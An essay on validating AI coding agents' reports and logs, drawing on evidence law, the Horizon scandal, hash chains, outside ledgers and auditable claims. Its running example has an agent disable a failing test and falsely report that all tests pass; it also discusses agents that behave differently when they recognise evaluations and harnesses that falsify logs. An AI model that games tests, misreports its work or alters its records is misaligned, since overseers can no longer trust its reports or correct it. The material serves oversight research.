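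The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) used the definition of "machine" in *Black's Law Dictionary* to point out that the phrase literally covers any computer printout. Testimony at a January hearing (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) criticized the draft for making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit models and algorithms. A few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also backed the rule. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr.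 on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should face the same scrutiny.

The most useful disagreement for overseers was about whether a court should ever admit AI output without an expert to explain it. Some commenters said it never should. Others replied that unbiased validation tests could show that a system was reliable even if nobody explained it. Under the Committee's redraft of May 2026, a party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but the judge may accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". The redraft also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side.

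The redraft's note adds a concession that matters more for language models. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But an expert may overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. This exception is right because nobody can yet fully trace why a large model wrote one sentence and not another. A strict demand for explanation would exclude almost everything an agent writes, even if the agent had proved reliable.

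The Committee didn't send the redraft out for comment but decided to consult technical experts in the fall, partly on whether any amendment was necessary. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a coalition of companies and defense lawyers, urged the Committee to begin with foundational issues. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the Committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026, and opened with a panel on deepfakes. No version of Rule 707 is in force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project, and the earliest the rule could take effect is December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the wait may at least show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

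Even if judges adopted Rule 707, it would probably not cover the message "all tests pass". The redraft's definition of AI easily covers a coding agent, but the rule applies only where a human would need to be an expert to give the same evidence. A developer who says that she ran the tests and they passed is an ordinary witness describing what she saw. The rule would therefore require validation of the agent's theory about why the payments doubled, but not of its report of what it did. An overseer has more need to validate the report, because a developer can check the theory against the code, and the agent misled her in the report.

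### What happened when England presumed that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England who relied on a computer record to show that the machine had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought the requirement was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from bad data. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from April 2000. Courts then returned to an older common-law presumption that a machine was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

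At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When the cash fell short, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, most of which the Post Office had brought itself.

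Seema Misra was one of them. At her trial in 2010 she argued that Horizon could be at fault, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for data that might show it. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2019, after 555 claimants sued the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors all along. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021. It held that the Post Office had known of serious doubts about Horizon and had in effect made defendants prove there was no loss. In May 2024, an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

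That statute did not change the presumption. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing it, and suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, not material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs.

Horizon does not clearly count against the process view, because the courts had stopped asking for the validation that the view requires. The presumption was also badly suited to the facts, since it required defendants to produce evidence of a fault when the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all such evidence. An outside auditor faces the same imbalance when only the developer knows how often its agent has misreported.

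Still, section 69 might not have prevented Misra's conviction. Prosecutors could satisfy it with a certificate from someone responsible for the computer, and Fujitsu would presumably have supplied one, since it supplied an engineer who testified in Horizon's defense. Rule 902(13) has a similar weakness, because a certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and the signer often works for the company that built the system.

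### An error rate for what?

A laboratory can measure a breath analyzer's error rate by feeding the device air with a known alcohol content and comparing the reading. An overseer could similarly sample a coding agent's runs, find out what happened in each, and count the false reports. The difficulty is deciding what to divide that count by to get an error rate.

Suppose the web shop checks 1,000 runs by its coding agent, with these invented results.

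| What happened in the run | Runs | Agent reported "all tests pass" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every test ran and passed | 900 | 900 |
| At least one test failed and the agent couldn't fix it | 100 | 20 |

The agent made a false report in 20 of 1,000 runs, or 2 percent. Of its 920 messages claiming success, 20 were false, or 2.2 percent, which is the figure a developer needs when she receives such a message and knows nothing else about the run. But in the 100 runs where the agent got stuck, it claimed success 20 times, or 20 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 2 percent, but the 20 percent is a better guide to what the agent does when honesty and approval conflict.

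The figures also depend on the tasks the agent is given. If the shop starts giving it harder ones, so that it gets stuck in 400 runs out of 1,000 and still claims success in a fifth of those, 80 of its 680 messages claiming success will be false. The share of false messages has risen from 2.2 to nearly 12 percent, although the agent hasn't changed. A breath analyzer's accuracy can vary with conditions too, but its errors don't depend on what result the driver wants. An agent's errors may cluster in the runs where a false report would win approval, so validation has to include many of those runs.

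That takes a lot of checking. If an overseer checks 300 independent runs in which the agent was stuck and finds no false reports, the true rate of false reports in such runs could still be as high as about 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level (0.99 to the 300th power is about 0.05). At the shop's original rate of one stuck run in ten, the overseer would have to look through about 3,000 runs to find those 300.

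The shop must also decide what counts as false. "All tests pass" might be literally true of the tests that ran, even if one was skipped, and a study that counted only literal falsehoods would miss that misleading message. Worse, a busy team might use the exit code to decide what happened. In the payment case the exit code was zero, so the study would record the misleading message as accurate. Validation needs a source that the agent couldn't affect, such as a person who reads the changed lines and reruns the original tests.

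### When a validation result expires

Under the note to Rule 707, judges should consider whether someone has validated the process "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". A police force can use the same model of breath analyzer for years, but companies change their agents often, and even a small change can affect the behavior that the overseer measured.

A new model has had different training, so it may behave differently when stuck, even if it does better on the same tasks. A new prompt can matter as much. If someone adds the line "do not stop until the tests pass", an agent that used to report failure may now look for another way to make the failure go away. A new tool can make a new kind of false report possible, since an agent can skip a test only if it can edit the test files. The harness is also part of the system that needs validating. If an update makes it drop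 old text sooner, the agent may leave out a skipped test that it would previously have mentioned.

So an error rate applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt, tools, harness and kind of task. Software teams already rerun their tests after every change, and the shop could still validate its agent in a similar way. It could keep a set of tasks with known answers, including some impossible tasks, and run the agent through them whenever it changes a component. It should also log the exact version of each component so that people can tell later which error rate applied to a run. Some drift will still go undetected, because a vendor may update a model without changing its name and the shop's own code changes every day.

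### Tests that the agent can recognize

An error rate measured in a test is useful only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to turn the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

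Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software. An agent could acquire a similar habit through training without anyone intending it, and there would be no line of code for an inspector to find. Even without a plan to deceive, a model that has met many exam-like tasks in training might be more careful when a task looks like one. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models a mixture of test material and real conversations and asked which was which. Given one random item of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test item as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, against 92 percent for the researchers' human baseline. Recognizing a test when asked about it doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, but an overseer can't rule this out by assuming that the model can't recognize tests.

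The sensible response is to measure behavior in real use, as the West Virginia researchers did on the road. An overseer can pick finished runs at random from real work and investigate them. Nothing marks these runs as tests while they are under way, so the agent has no cue to behave differently. An agent that treated every run as a possible test would not be a problem, since it would behave well everywhere. However, these audits find harm only after it has happened, and they may miss rare but serious failures. Staged tests are still better for finding those failures, provided the overseer treats a good result as weaker evidence than the same result from real work.

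### How far to trust each record of the payment bug

The process view is most useful for the exit code, which the hearsay view did not exclude. The build server had long reported correctly how processes ended, but the developer used the exit code to judge whether refunds worked, and nobody had validated it for that purpose. The note to Rule 707 lists this among the dangers of AI evidence and calls it "function creep", the use of a process for a purpose it was never meant to serve. The *Vinhnee* court's questions about access would also have revealed that the agent controlled what went into the test run.

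To test the harness log, the shop could replace the model with a script that issues 200 known commands, including some with very long outputs and some edits that fail, and count how many appear complete in the log. That would take an afternoon, and the shop would learn more from it than from a vendor's certificate. The code host's record needs less testing, because comparing two versions of a file is a fixed procedure and the host's other customers would soon notice if it listed the wrong lines.

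The closing message is a harder case, because an error rate describes a group of runs and the developer has to decide about one. On the figures above, if she had only the message, the odds that it was true would be 45 to 1, and she might reasonably release a minor change on that basis. Then she opens the harness log and finds the failed refund test and the skip. These place the run among the 100 in which the agent was stuck, rather than the 900 in which everything passed. Every message claiming success in those 100 runs was false.

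## The case for relying on custody and on records the agent did not write

In the payment case, the developer learned more about her run from the harness log than from any error rate. That was possible only because the log recorded the failed test and the skip, and nobody had removed them before she looked. The custody view concerns those two conditions, and would check the log against records that neither the agent nor its harness could write or alter.

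### What a chain of custody proves in court

A laboratory's finding of cocaine matters only if the laboratory tested the powder that police seized. A chain of custody shows that it did. Some objects don't need one. Under *U.S. v. Cardenas*, a 1989 federal appeals decision (vLex), a witness can simply identify an object that is unique, easy to recognize and fairly resistant to change. An engraved watch would probably qualify, but powder would not. According to a 1980 military appeals court opinion (Cetient), a party offering something like powder will commonly have to trace custody completely enough to make a swap or contamination improbable. An agent's log is more like the powder, because anyone with write access can change an ordinary text file without leaving a mark.

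Courts don't demand a perfect chain of custody. Giannelli (1983), in *Chain of Custody and the Handling of Real Evidence*, concluded that a party should call as witnesses at least the main people who handled the item. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), quoted in *Constantino Torres v. The State of Texas*, the Supreme Court said that not everyone with relevant testimony about the chain must appear in person.

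Gaps in custody usually affect the weight of evidence, not its admissibility. The Illinois State Bar Association's summary *U.S. v. Simmons* (2010) describes a bank robbery trial in which the police couldn't account for a pair of gloves for part of the time after the arrest. The Seventh Circuit let the conviction stand. There was no evidence of tampering, and the defendant accepted that the robber had worn those gloves. In a case about recorded phone calls, available on FindLaw, the same court assumed that police don't tamper with evidence in their custody unless there are signs that they did. The UNC School of Government's *Real Evidence* (2024) states that possible contamination doesn't make physical evidence inadmissible in North Carolina either.

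This leniency makes sense for gloves in a police locker, because jurors can understand that the gloves were unaccounted for one afternoon and give them less weight. An overseer can sensibly borrow the rule about weight, since a log with an unexplained gap may still be useful. The presumption that nobody tampered is harder to justify for an agent's log, because an agent with shell access might be able to edit its log with one command, whereas replacing a pair of gloves takes a dishonest officer and some effort.

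For digital copies, Rule 902(14) lets a party replace much of this testimony with a comparison of hash values. The committee note in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* explains the usual method. An algorithm computes a hash value, a sequence of characters, from the contents of a file or drive. The original and the copy are almost certainly exact duplicates if their hash values match, and are not identical if the values differ. As under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify the match instead of testifying to it.

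According to the note, a certificate "can only establish that the proffered item is authentic". A defendant whose hard drive the police copied can still object that a document on it is hearsay, or that someone else put it there. Similarly, if the web shop sends an auditor its harness log with a matching hash value, the auditor knows that she has the same file as the shop, but not what happened to the file before anyone computed the first hash.

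### How a hash chain works

A hash chain narrows that window by protecting each entry soon after the harness writes it. Suppose the log of the payment run has three entries. The fingerprints below are invented and have four characters each. Fingerprints from SHA-256, a common algorithm, have 64.

1. The harness writes "refund test failed" and computes the fingerprint of that text, 7c1e.
2. It writes "skip line added to refund test", attaches 7c1e, and computes the fingerprint of the two together, a940.
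3. It writes "239 passed, 1 skipped", attaches a940, and computes a final fingerprint, 03bd.

An overseer checks the log by recalculating each fingerprint, starting with the first entry. If somebody has changed that entry to "refund test passed", its fingerprint will be, say, e52f, but the second entry will still contain 7c1e. Correcting the second entry changes its fingerprint too, so the third entry no longer matches. A forger who controls the whole file can update every later entry and remove all the mismatches, but the final fingerprint will no longer be 03bd, and only someone who kept 03bd somewhere else will notice.

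| What someone does to the log | Does the chain alone expose it? | Does it help to hold 03bd elsewhere? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewords entry 1 | Yes | Not needed |
| Removes entry 2 | Yes | Not needed |
| Swaps entries 2 and 3 | Yes | Not needed |
| Removes entry 3 | No | Yes |
| Rewords entry 1 and recomputes every fingerprint | No | Yes |
| Writes a false entry 3 in the first place | No | No |
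| Never writes entry 2 | No | No |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that handles the first five rows. It groups events into batches, computes a fingerprint for each batch and posts the fingerprint to a public blockchain, where the agent's operator can't change it. In tests on simulated agent runs, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It also caught every attempt to show different histories to different people.

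Neither a chain nor a public copy of its last fingerprint helps with the last two rows. If the harness falsely writes "240 passed" as its third entry, the algorithm still computes a valid fingerprint for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals, and they accept that once an attacker controls the machine, the system can't guarantee that new entries are true. Signatures have the same limit. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), whose system *NovaFabric* signs and timestamps the record of a whole agent run, warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. His tests also show that a record can have integrity without being complete. The system rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried and recorded every expected model and tool call, but it captured only about 65 percent of the evidence that the test scenarios called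 for.

### What deployed harnesses keep

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None keeps one. Three keep an append-only log, but the harness writes it, and in one case also computes a checksum for it. The other thirteen keep nothing similar. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found no log that an outsider could check. Human checkers re-judged other features of the frameworks but not this one, and the audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

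The team then gave one of the harnesses, aider, a hash chain and made it falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs, it omitted the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, reporting that the whole test suite had been rerun and that every test passed. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, so it caught none of the falsehoods. This follows from how a hash chain works, and one run would have been enough to demonstrate it. The result is still worth showing to a buyer whose vendor offers a "tamper-proof" log as proof of what an agent did.

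### What readers notice in a log

A careful reader of a log might catch problems that a hash chain can't detect. Dai and colleagues tested this by running five harnesses, all with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes. Three models and a panel of human volunteers then read logs from the 140 runs. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes, both of which the benchmark itself had recorded.

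For one test, a script removed, changed or invented one entry in each of 115 logs. The team improved the script until Claude Sonnet 5, comparing both versions side by side, could pick out the altered one only slightly more often than by guessing. DeepSeek's model did a little better, picking correctly 61 percent of the time. The readers saw only one version at a time.

| Reader | Named the fault in the code | Called altered logs altered | Called clean logs altered | Evidence that was corroborated | Evidence it labeled corroborated |
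| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 69% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 41% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 48% | 94% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% | Not measured | Not measured |

The first column of results is a good reason to keep self-written logs. When the models saw only the final code, they named the fault in at most 17 percent of runs. They did far better with the log, although the two outside items also helped.

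The last two columns show whether the models knew what their answers rested on. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and label each one as corroborated or as only the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then identified who had written each passage. The rule was lenient, because it counted tool output as corroboration even when the harness had filed it. All three models still overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Depending on the model, 4 to 15 percent of the quotations were not in the material.

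Gemini flagged 85 percent of the altered logs, but it also flagged two in five clean ones. Missing entries were especially hard to detect. When the team asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 clean logs for which it gave a usable answer. DeepSeek's model flagged more of the clean logs (11 of 14) than of the incomplete ones (8 of 14).

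Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the invented paragraph about passing tests in all 14 runs when asked whether the log was faithful. When asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report, again in all 14. An overseer who uses a model as a reviewer should therefore ask it separately whether the log is faithful, since a request for a summary may not lead it to flag invented text.

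### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

A harness has to call the model and act on the machine, whatever it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues recorded both from outside the harness, using a separate process that kept a ledger of every request to the model, every reply, every program started and every file changed. A script then compared the ledger with the harness log, treating anything missing from the log as an omission and anything found only in the log as an addition or a rewording.

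The script needed exemptions because harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes to or from the model. The most common example was the last tool output of a run, which the harness logs but does not need to send back to the model. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on when the team chose these exemptions.

| Logs | Rules | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged for added or changed text |
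| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro as agent, five harnesses | Exemptions named beforehand | Not reported separately | 37 of 115 |
| The same logs | Further exemptions added after reading such logs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 as agent, three harnesses | All fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 as agent, the other two harnesses | The same rules, unchanged | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

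The drop from 37 false alarms to 1 is weak evidence, because the team had seen logs of that kind when it wrote the later exemptions. The last two rows are better evidence, though even with no false alarms in 140 logs, the true rate could be around 2 percent. (The 52 in the bottom row includes five omissions that the preregistered scoring script missed because it couldn't read one harness's database properly.) The team also tested the comparison against a model that was trying to get false entries past it, and fixed a weakness the test exposed.

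Comparing a log with a faithful second account reveals changes, as expected. More usefully, a fairly simple script can make the comparison on the untidy logs that real harnesses produce, without overwhelming the overseer with false alarms. Giving the ledger to a model to read worked much less well. The three models named the fault about as often with it as without it, and most of what they quoted from it was the agent's own words.

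The comparison also revealed a logging fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several at once, or includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't recognize, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the logs, spread over 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent never ran the calls it rejected, so its logs weren't wrong about what happened to the files. But an overseer checking whether the agent had first tried something worse would have found no record of the rejected calls and no sign that anything was missing. Across 365 unaltered logs, the team found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

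In another experiment, similar to the payment case, the team changed a harness so that it replaced a failing test result with a passing one before the model or the log received it. The ledger's record of model traffic therefore contained the false result, but its record of programs contained the real exit code. The exit code exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs that had a failing result to replace, and it raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

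An outside record is useful only if it covers the fact in dispute. In the payment case, the ledger's record of file changes would have contained the skip. Looking for a falsified exit code would not have helped, because the code was genuine. Comparing the log with the ledger would not have raised any doubt about the agent's message either, because the model did write "all tests pass" and both records would have contained those words.

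These experiments covered five harnesses and a single operator, with tasks that lasted a few minutes. The hash-chain test used a harness that took only one turn per run. Agents that work for days produce much longer logs, with more legitimate text that a script could misread.

### Stating a claim that records can settle

To choose the right outside record, an overseer first has to know exactly what claim it should test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable if four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence:

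- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The verdict is "supported" if the evidence shows that every relevant action was captured and that each one complied. It is "contradicted" if the records show at least one violation. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. Nian and colleagues use these three outcomes for a single action, and this approach extends them to claims about many actions.

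Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm's agent summarizes documents and emails them, and the firm says that a person approves every external email. He narrows the firm's claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under the firm's policy, each of these emails needs a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand, and it must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

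Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. She can't decide the claim from that, because a configuration doesn't record emails. Next she examines one email on which all three logs agree. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. That email complied, but she still can't decide the claim, because it covers every email.

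Another email went to a press contact. The gateway logged the delivery, and the agent's log contains a user's confirmation from the chat interface. But the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant, and this contradicts the claim. The confirmation doesn't change this, because the policy requires a grant from the server and the auditor's only evidence of the confirmation is an entry written by the agent's own software.

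For a third email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao thinks it would be a mistake to report a violation, since the approval may have existed. He would report the lost log as a separate failing. (What the law lets a court infer from a missing record is a further question.)

In the last variation, the agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies, but it lists three emails and the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Until another record identifies the sender, the auditor can't decide whether that email broke the policy.

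### Why one exception is enough

Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can never support a claim of full compliance. Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logged both. Its log would be identical if it had also sent a third email without a grant and left it out.

An auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both versions. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so if she must never give a wrong verdict, she has to answer "undecidable". The same argument works for a log of any length, because one unlogged violation can always be added to the events without changing any entry. Signing the log, chaining it or giving its fingerprints to an outsider makes no difference, because the missing email was never in it.

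The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out but never invent them, and that the outside writers are accurate. The first assumption is generous, given how easily aider's harness was made to invent a paragraph, but it makes the result stronger, because even a log with no invented actions can't show that it is complete. The proof also demands a rule that is never wrong, which is stricter than most overseers need. A developer may reasonably accept some risk and treat a clean log as evidence of compliance, but she is then judging how likely it is that the agent complied.

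The claim is much easier to disprove than to confirm because it covers every email. A single delivery without a grant disproves it, while ten thousand approved emails in the agent's log don't rule out an unapproved one. To show that a grant is missing, the auditor needs a complete log of grants.

The web shop could apply the method to a claim that every change released this quarter followed its rule against disabling tests without approval. The code host holds the changed lines, and the shop could keep approvals in a system that the agent can't write to. If the approval record was complete and contained no approval for skipping the refund test, the skipped test would contradict the claim, regardless of the agent's message and the exit code. To support the claim, somebody would have to show that the shop builds every release from the code host and then check every change for disabled tests.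 This would take much more work than contradicting the claim, but most of it could be automated.

### Cost, privacy and who holds the ledger

Keeping a second record takes little computing time or storage. The ledger that Dai and colleagues used has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks. Their version held 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite the whole log at every step and the team stored each rewrite. Passing a model call through the recorder added about a millisecond. Agent Flight Recorder adds 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events costs $2.30. Staff time probably matters more, since someone has to write and maintain rules for each log format and investigate the alarms.

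Privacy is a more serious objection. A full ledger of an agent's model traffic contains a second copy of every customer record the agent read, which gives thieves a second place to steal them from. Zhao would keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, and would limit who can access them and how long the firm stores them. In his email case, the gateway needs to log the attachment's fingerprint but not the attachment. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events without exposing the rest. But an auditor can use a fingerprint only to check a document they already have, not to recover one that the agent's log left out. The shop could sensibly keep full copies of changes to its test files, which should contain no customer data, and only fingerprints of the payment records.

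A company that controls both the log and the ledger can use the ledger to check its agent, but the ledger gives outsiders little reason to believe the company. In the Horizon cases, a second log on Fujitsu's own servers would not have helped Seema Misra much unless someone else had held a copy.

Dai and colleagues tried using the model provider as the outside party, since providers may store their customers' calls. For the first three harnesses with GPT-5.5, they retrieved all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only about three-quarters of the calls. The check also loses much of its value when the company running the agent built the model, because the provider is then not an outside party.

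Publishing fingerprints is an alternative that doesn't depend on the provider. It stops an operator from rewriting old entries, but not from writing false ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues think it is worthwhile mainly when parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. For a company's internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.

### Actions and reasons that no record covers

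An agent with a shell and internet access could send a document through a web form, and the mail gateway would have no trace of it. Adding more logs doesn't solve this, because there may always be another route, so the operator has to close the other routes. Dai and colleagues did so for 84 of their runs by putting the harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the recorder, and no connection succeeded by any other path. This is practical for an agent that edits code, but much less so for one that browses the web and uses an employee's accounts. The operator of such an agent should probably make a narrower claim, such as one about the emails that passed through the gateway.

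Finally, outside records don't show intent. In Zhao's case, no log can establish what the user understood when confirming the email to the press contact. In the payment case, the code host's record proves that the agent disabled the refund test, but not why. A ledger of model traffic might contain an explanation, but only in the agent's own words. The developer can reverse the change without knowing the reason, but she will find it harder to decide whether to assign the agent the next payment bug to fix.

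## The case for weighing every record instead of excluding any

A developer who wants to know why the agent skipped the refund test has good reason to distrust the agent's explanation. On the free-weighing view, she should still read it along with her other evidence and decide how much weight to give each item. Lawyers call this approach free proof, or the free evaluation of evidence.

### Bentham and free proof in Europe

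Late medieval courts in continental Europe fixed the value of evidence in advance, as Lee (2025) describes in *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding*. Two eyewitnesses of good character proved a fact, and so did a confession, even one obtained by torture. A single eyewitness counted for less, and circumstantial evidence counted least.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) thought it irrational to fix the weight of evidence by category or to exclude it by category, because either way the law settles how good an item is before anyone has looked at it. He wanted courts to admit everything relevant and to exclude an item only to prevent a greater harm, such as excessive delay or expense. He compared rules that protect defendants by excluding evidence, which don't help a court find the culprit, to the foxhunter's custom of giving the fox a head start for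 better sport. He did rank hearsay low, and would have done without it where the court could easily question the original speaker.

Free proof became established in civil-law systems, which are based on legal codes and found in continental Europe and many other countries. Their judges may consider nearly all relevant evidence that the authorities obtained lawfully, and no rule fixes how much weight they must give it. They usually have to give written reasons, so an appeal court can check how they reached the verdict from the evidence. An overseer who weighs records freely would do well to write down reasons too, because a colleague can easily challenge a note that reads "relied mainly on the closing message".

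Common-law countries such as England and the United States kept many exclusionary rules, and the usual explanation is the jury. The American scholar James Bradley Thayer, whom Nance quotes in *Missing Evidence* (1991), called evidence law "the child of the jury system". In the orthodox version of this explanation, which Dufraimont describes in *Evidence Law and the Jury*, judges have to control what jurors hear because untrained jurors lack the competence to evaluate evidence. If the rules have no other purpose, a safety team whose job is reading logs doesn't need them. Many judges seem to think they don't need the rules either, since they relax them when they sit without a jury.

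### What a denial is worth

Free weighing still requires some way to work out how much an item should count. Probability theory supplies a formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a violation before the overseer considers the item, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the item if there was a violation, divided by the chance of seeing it if there wasn't. An item with a ratio of one doesn't change the odds.

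In another invented case, an agent breaks a company rule in 2 percent of its runs, so the odds of a violation are 1 to 49. After each run, the overseer asks the agent whether it broke the rule. The agent denies it in 99 percent of clean runs and in 60 percent of violating runs. In all other runs, it admits a violation. A denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61, and lowers the odds of a violation to about 1 to 81, a probability of 1.2 percent. An admission has a ratio of 0.40/0.01, or 40, and raises the probability to about 45 percent.

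The company also keeps an independent record, which shows a violation in 95 percent of violating runs and, by mistake, in 1 percent of clean ones. When this record shows no violation, its likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. The table gives the results for 10,000 runs.

| What the overseer has | Violating runs | Clean runs | Probability of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
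| Denial | 120 | 9,702 | 1.2% |
| Admission | 80 | 98 | 45% |
| Denial, and the independent record is silent | 6 | 9,605 | 0.06% |
| Denial, but the independent record shows a violation | 114 | 97 | 54% |
| Admission, but the independent record is silent | 4 | 97 | 4% |

An overseer who ignored the agent's denials would lose very little, but ignoring its admissions would be a bad mistake. By following up 178 admissions, the overseer finds 80 of the 200 violations. An overseer who ignored everything the agent said about itself, and had no independent record, would have to search all 10,000 runs for them. This is a good argument for Bentham's side, because a rule excluding the agent's statements would exclude the useful admissions along with the denials.

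The results are only as good as the rates that go into them, so free weighing depends on the testing that the process view demands, repeated whenever the agent changes. Suppose the next version denies violations in 99 percent of violating runs too. A denial then has a ratio of one and leaves the probability at 2 percent, while an overseer with the old figures still believes it is 1.2 percent. (How truthful trained admissions are in practice is a question for experiments.)

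### Why a second reader of the same log adds little

Multiplying one ratio by the next is correct only if errors in the two items are independent. Otherwise, the overseer has to calculate the second ratio using only runs where the first item had the same result. This hardly matters for the independent record, because it misses only 10 of the 200 violations. Even if the agent had denied all ten, the probability of a violation after a denial and a record showing none would be about 0.1 percent instead of 0.06 percent.

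Whether the logs captured a violation matters a great deal when an overseer adds a second reviewer. Suppose that in 40 of the 120 violating runs in which the agent denied everything, the harness recorded no trace of the violation. A reviewer model reads the logs and catches three-quarters of the other 80, so it catches 60 violations and misses 60. The overseer then adds a second reviewer that also has a record of catching half of all violations, and expects it to reduce the number missed from 60 to 30.

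The second reviewer can catch only violations that left a trace in the log, which is 20 of the remaining 60. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, it catches 15 of those 20, and 45 violations remain. If it is a copy of the first reviewer and tends to overlook the same things, it might catch 5. Even a hundred more reviewers would leave the 40 violations that are missing from the log. The independent record would leave about 3, if the violations it misses are unrelated to those missing from the log.

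The payment case has a milder version of this problem. The exit code has a likelihood ratio close to one on whether the agent skipped a test, so it adds almost no support to the agent's message, even though the two seem to agree. The changed lines have a very large ratio.

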